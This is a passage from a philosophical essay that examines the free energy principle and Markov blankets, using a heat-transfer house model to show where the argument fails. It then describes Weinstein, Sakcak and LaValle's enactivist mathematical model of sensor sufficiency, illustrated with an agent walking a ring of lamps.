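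An organism can also act, which changes the boundary state. On this view, perception changes predictions to fit the inputs, and action changes the inputs to fit the predictions (Mangalam, 2025, *The myth of the Bayesian brain*). A person's body temperature is nearly always close to 37 degrees, so a much lower one is surprising, and putting on a coat reduces the surprise. Friston's followers regard staying alive, perceiving and acting as cases of one process.

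Nobody thinks the block believes anything. Swapping the labels "inside" and "outside" would leave the equations unchanged, but the left block would then have beliefs about the right one. Virgo and colleagues began their work partly to remove the technical assumptions behind the principle. They note that their ψ resembles the map from inside temperatures to beliefs, but they don't know whether the two results are precisely related.

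### Where the reasoning fails

The blocks influence one another equally in both directions, and the argument depends on this. Now consider a house in which the wall follows the street's temperature and the room follows the wall's, while neither noticeably warms the street:

dη/dt = −η + noise

db/dt = η − b

dμ/dt = b − μ

Street and room still affect each other only through the wall, but the wall is not a Markov blanket, because the street and room temperatures have a correlation of about −0.58 for a given wall temperature. This happens because the room lags behind the wall. If the room is unusually warm for the wall's present temperature, the wall must have been warmer recently. The wall is therefore cooling, which means that the street is colder than the wall.

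The fourth step fails here as well. When the wall is at 4 degrees, the street averages 4 and the room averages 3, so a room at 3 degrees stands for a street at 4. A room at 3.5 degrees would have to cool to improve its belief, but according to the equation it warms. Animals are more like the house than the blocks in this respect, because the effect of light on the eye is very different from any effect the eye has on light.

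A defender of the principle can condition on the wall's whole temperature history instead of its present temperature. That history determines the temperatures of both the street and the room, so once it is known, neither gives any further information about the other, and the wall again counts as a boundary. But this result concerns whole histories, and a new argument is needed to show what can be inferred about the street from the room's present temperature. A defender can also restrict the principle to systems that meet its conditions, but whether brains meet them is then an empirical question.

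Mangalam complains that people have applied Markov blankets, which are statistical boundaries, to neurons, organs and even candle flames. Where such a boundary falls depends on which variables the modeller includes, whereas a cell builds its membrane and dies if the membrane fails. So finding a Markov blanket in a model doesn't show that there is an agent on one side of it.

Part of the tension that Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer find between enactivism and the free energy principle comes from the steady distribution the principle starts from. This distribution requires a fixed set of states that the system keeps revisiting, but a living thing changes what it can do as it develops, and it dies. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model of a cell, random disturbances would eventually push the cell past the point where it could recover, so over unlimited time its least surprising condition would be death.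 A defender can reply that the distribution describes only the period while the organism lives. This works well for body temperature over a week, but not for a child who is learning to read.

Mangalam's main objection is that the principle is so flexible that no result could refute it. Friston accepts that it can't be refuted, and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which provides a general way to derive testable equations. On this view, experiments test more specific theories, such as the theory that neurons pass on only the errors in their predictions. This defence is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the principle alone shows that brains contain beliefs. Bruineberg (2018), in *Anticipating Affordances*, keeps the principle but interprets it in ecological and enactive terms, arguing that "the anticipating brain is not a scientist" and that its anticipation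 prepares the animal for the affordances around it.

### Mathematics without content

In *An Enactivist-Inspired Mathematical Model of Cognition*, Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022) ask what mathematics of the mind even Hutto and Myin could accept. They take five enactivist tenets as axioms, including that brain, body and environment form one inseparable system and that the brain has no states with content. They don't argue for these tenets, and they intend their theory only for basic minds without language.

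The main notion is sufficiency, which is a property of some ways of sorting the states of an agent and its surroundings into classes. A sorting is sufficient if the present class and the next action always determine the next class. That is, if x and y are in the same class, then any action u leads from them to states that are in the same class as each other. Sufficiency depends only on whether an outside observer could reliably predict how the agent's pattern of sensing and moving will continue from the pattern itself, and not on whether a state in the head matches a fact outside it.

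Suppose an agent walks one cell at a time round a ring of six cells, with lamps in cells 1 and 4, and its sensor distinguishes only light from dark. This sorting is not sufficient, because it doesn't determine what the agent will sense next: after a dark cell, the next may be dark or lit. To make it sufficient, we have to split the dark cells into those just after a lamp and those just before one, which gives three classes. Weinstein and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one coarsest way to refine a sensor's sorting to make it sufficient. If the agent moved three cells at a time, it would always go from light to light or from dark to dark, so the original two classes would be sufficient. The relevant classes therefore depend on the agent's body as well as on the ring, which is a precise version of the enactivist claim that an organism helps to bring forth its world.

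A task may not require a sorting that is sufficient for prediction. Weinstein and colleagues call a sensor strategically sufficient for a goal if the agent could in principle use it to reach that goal. An agent that has to find a lamp can walk until it senses light, so it doesn't need to tell the two kinds of dark cell apart. The same goal may also allow several different minimal ways of refining a sensor, which they compare to different adaptations to the same demands.

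But if the agent has to stop in the cell just before a lamp, it can't sense which dark cell it is in. A three-state counter that advances one state with each step would solve the problem. Its states would then change in step with the three classes, which is the relation in Wonham's equation for an internal model. Weinstein and colleagues can describe this without attributing content to the counter. Under the definition used here, though, the counter is a representation, because it stands in for a position the agent can't sense and the agent relies on it to stop in the right place.
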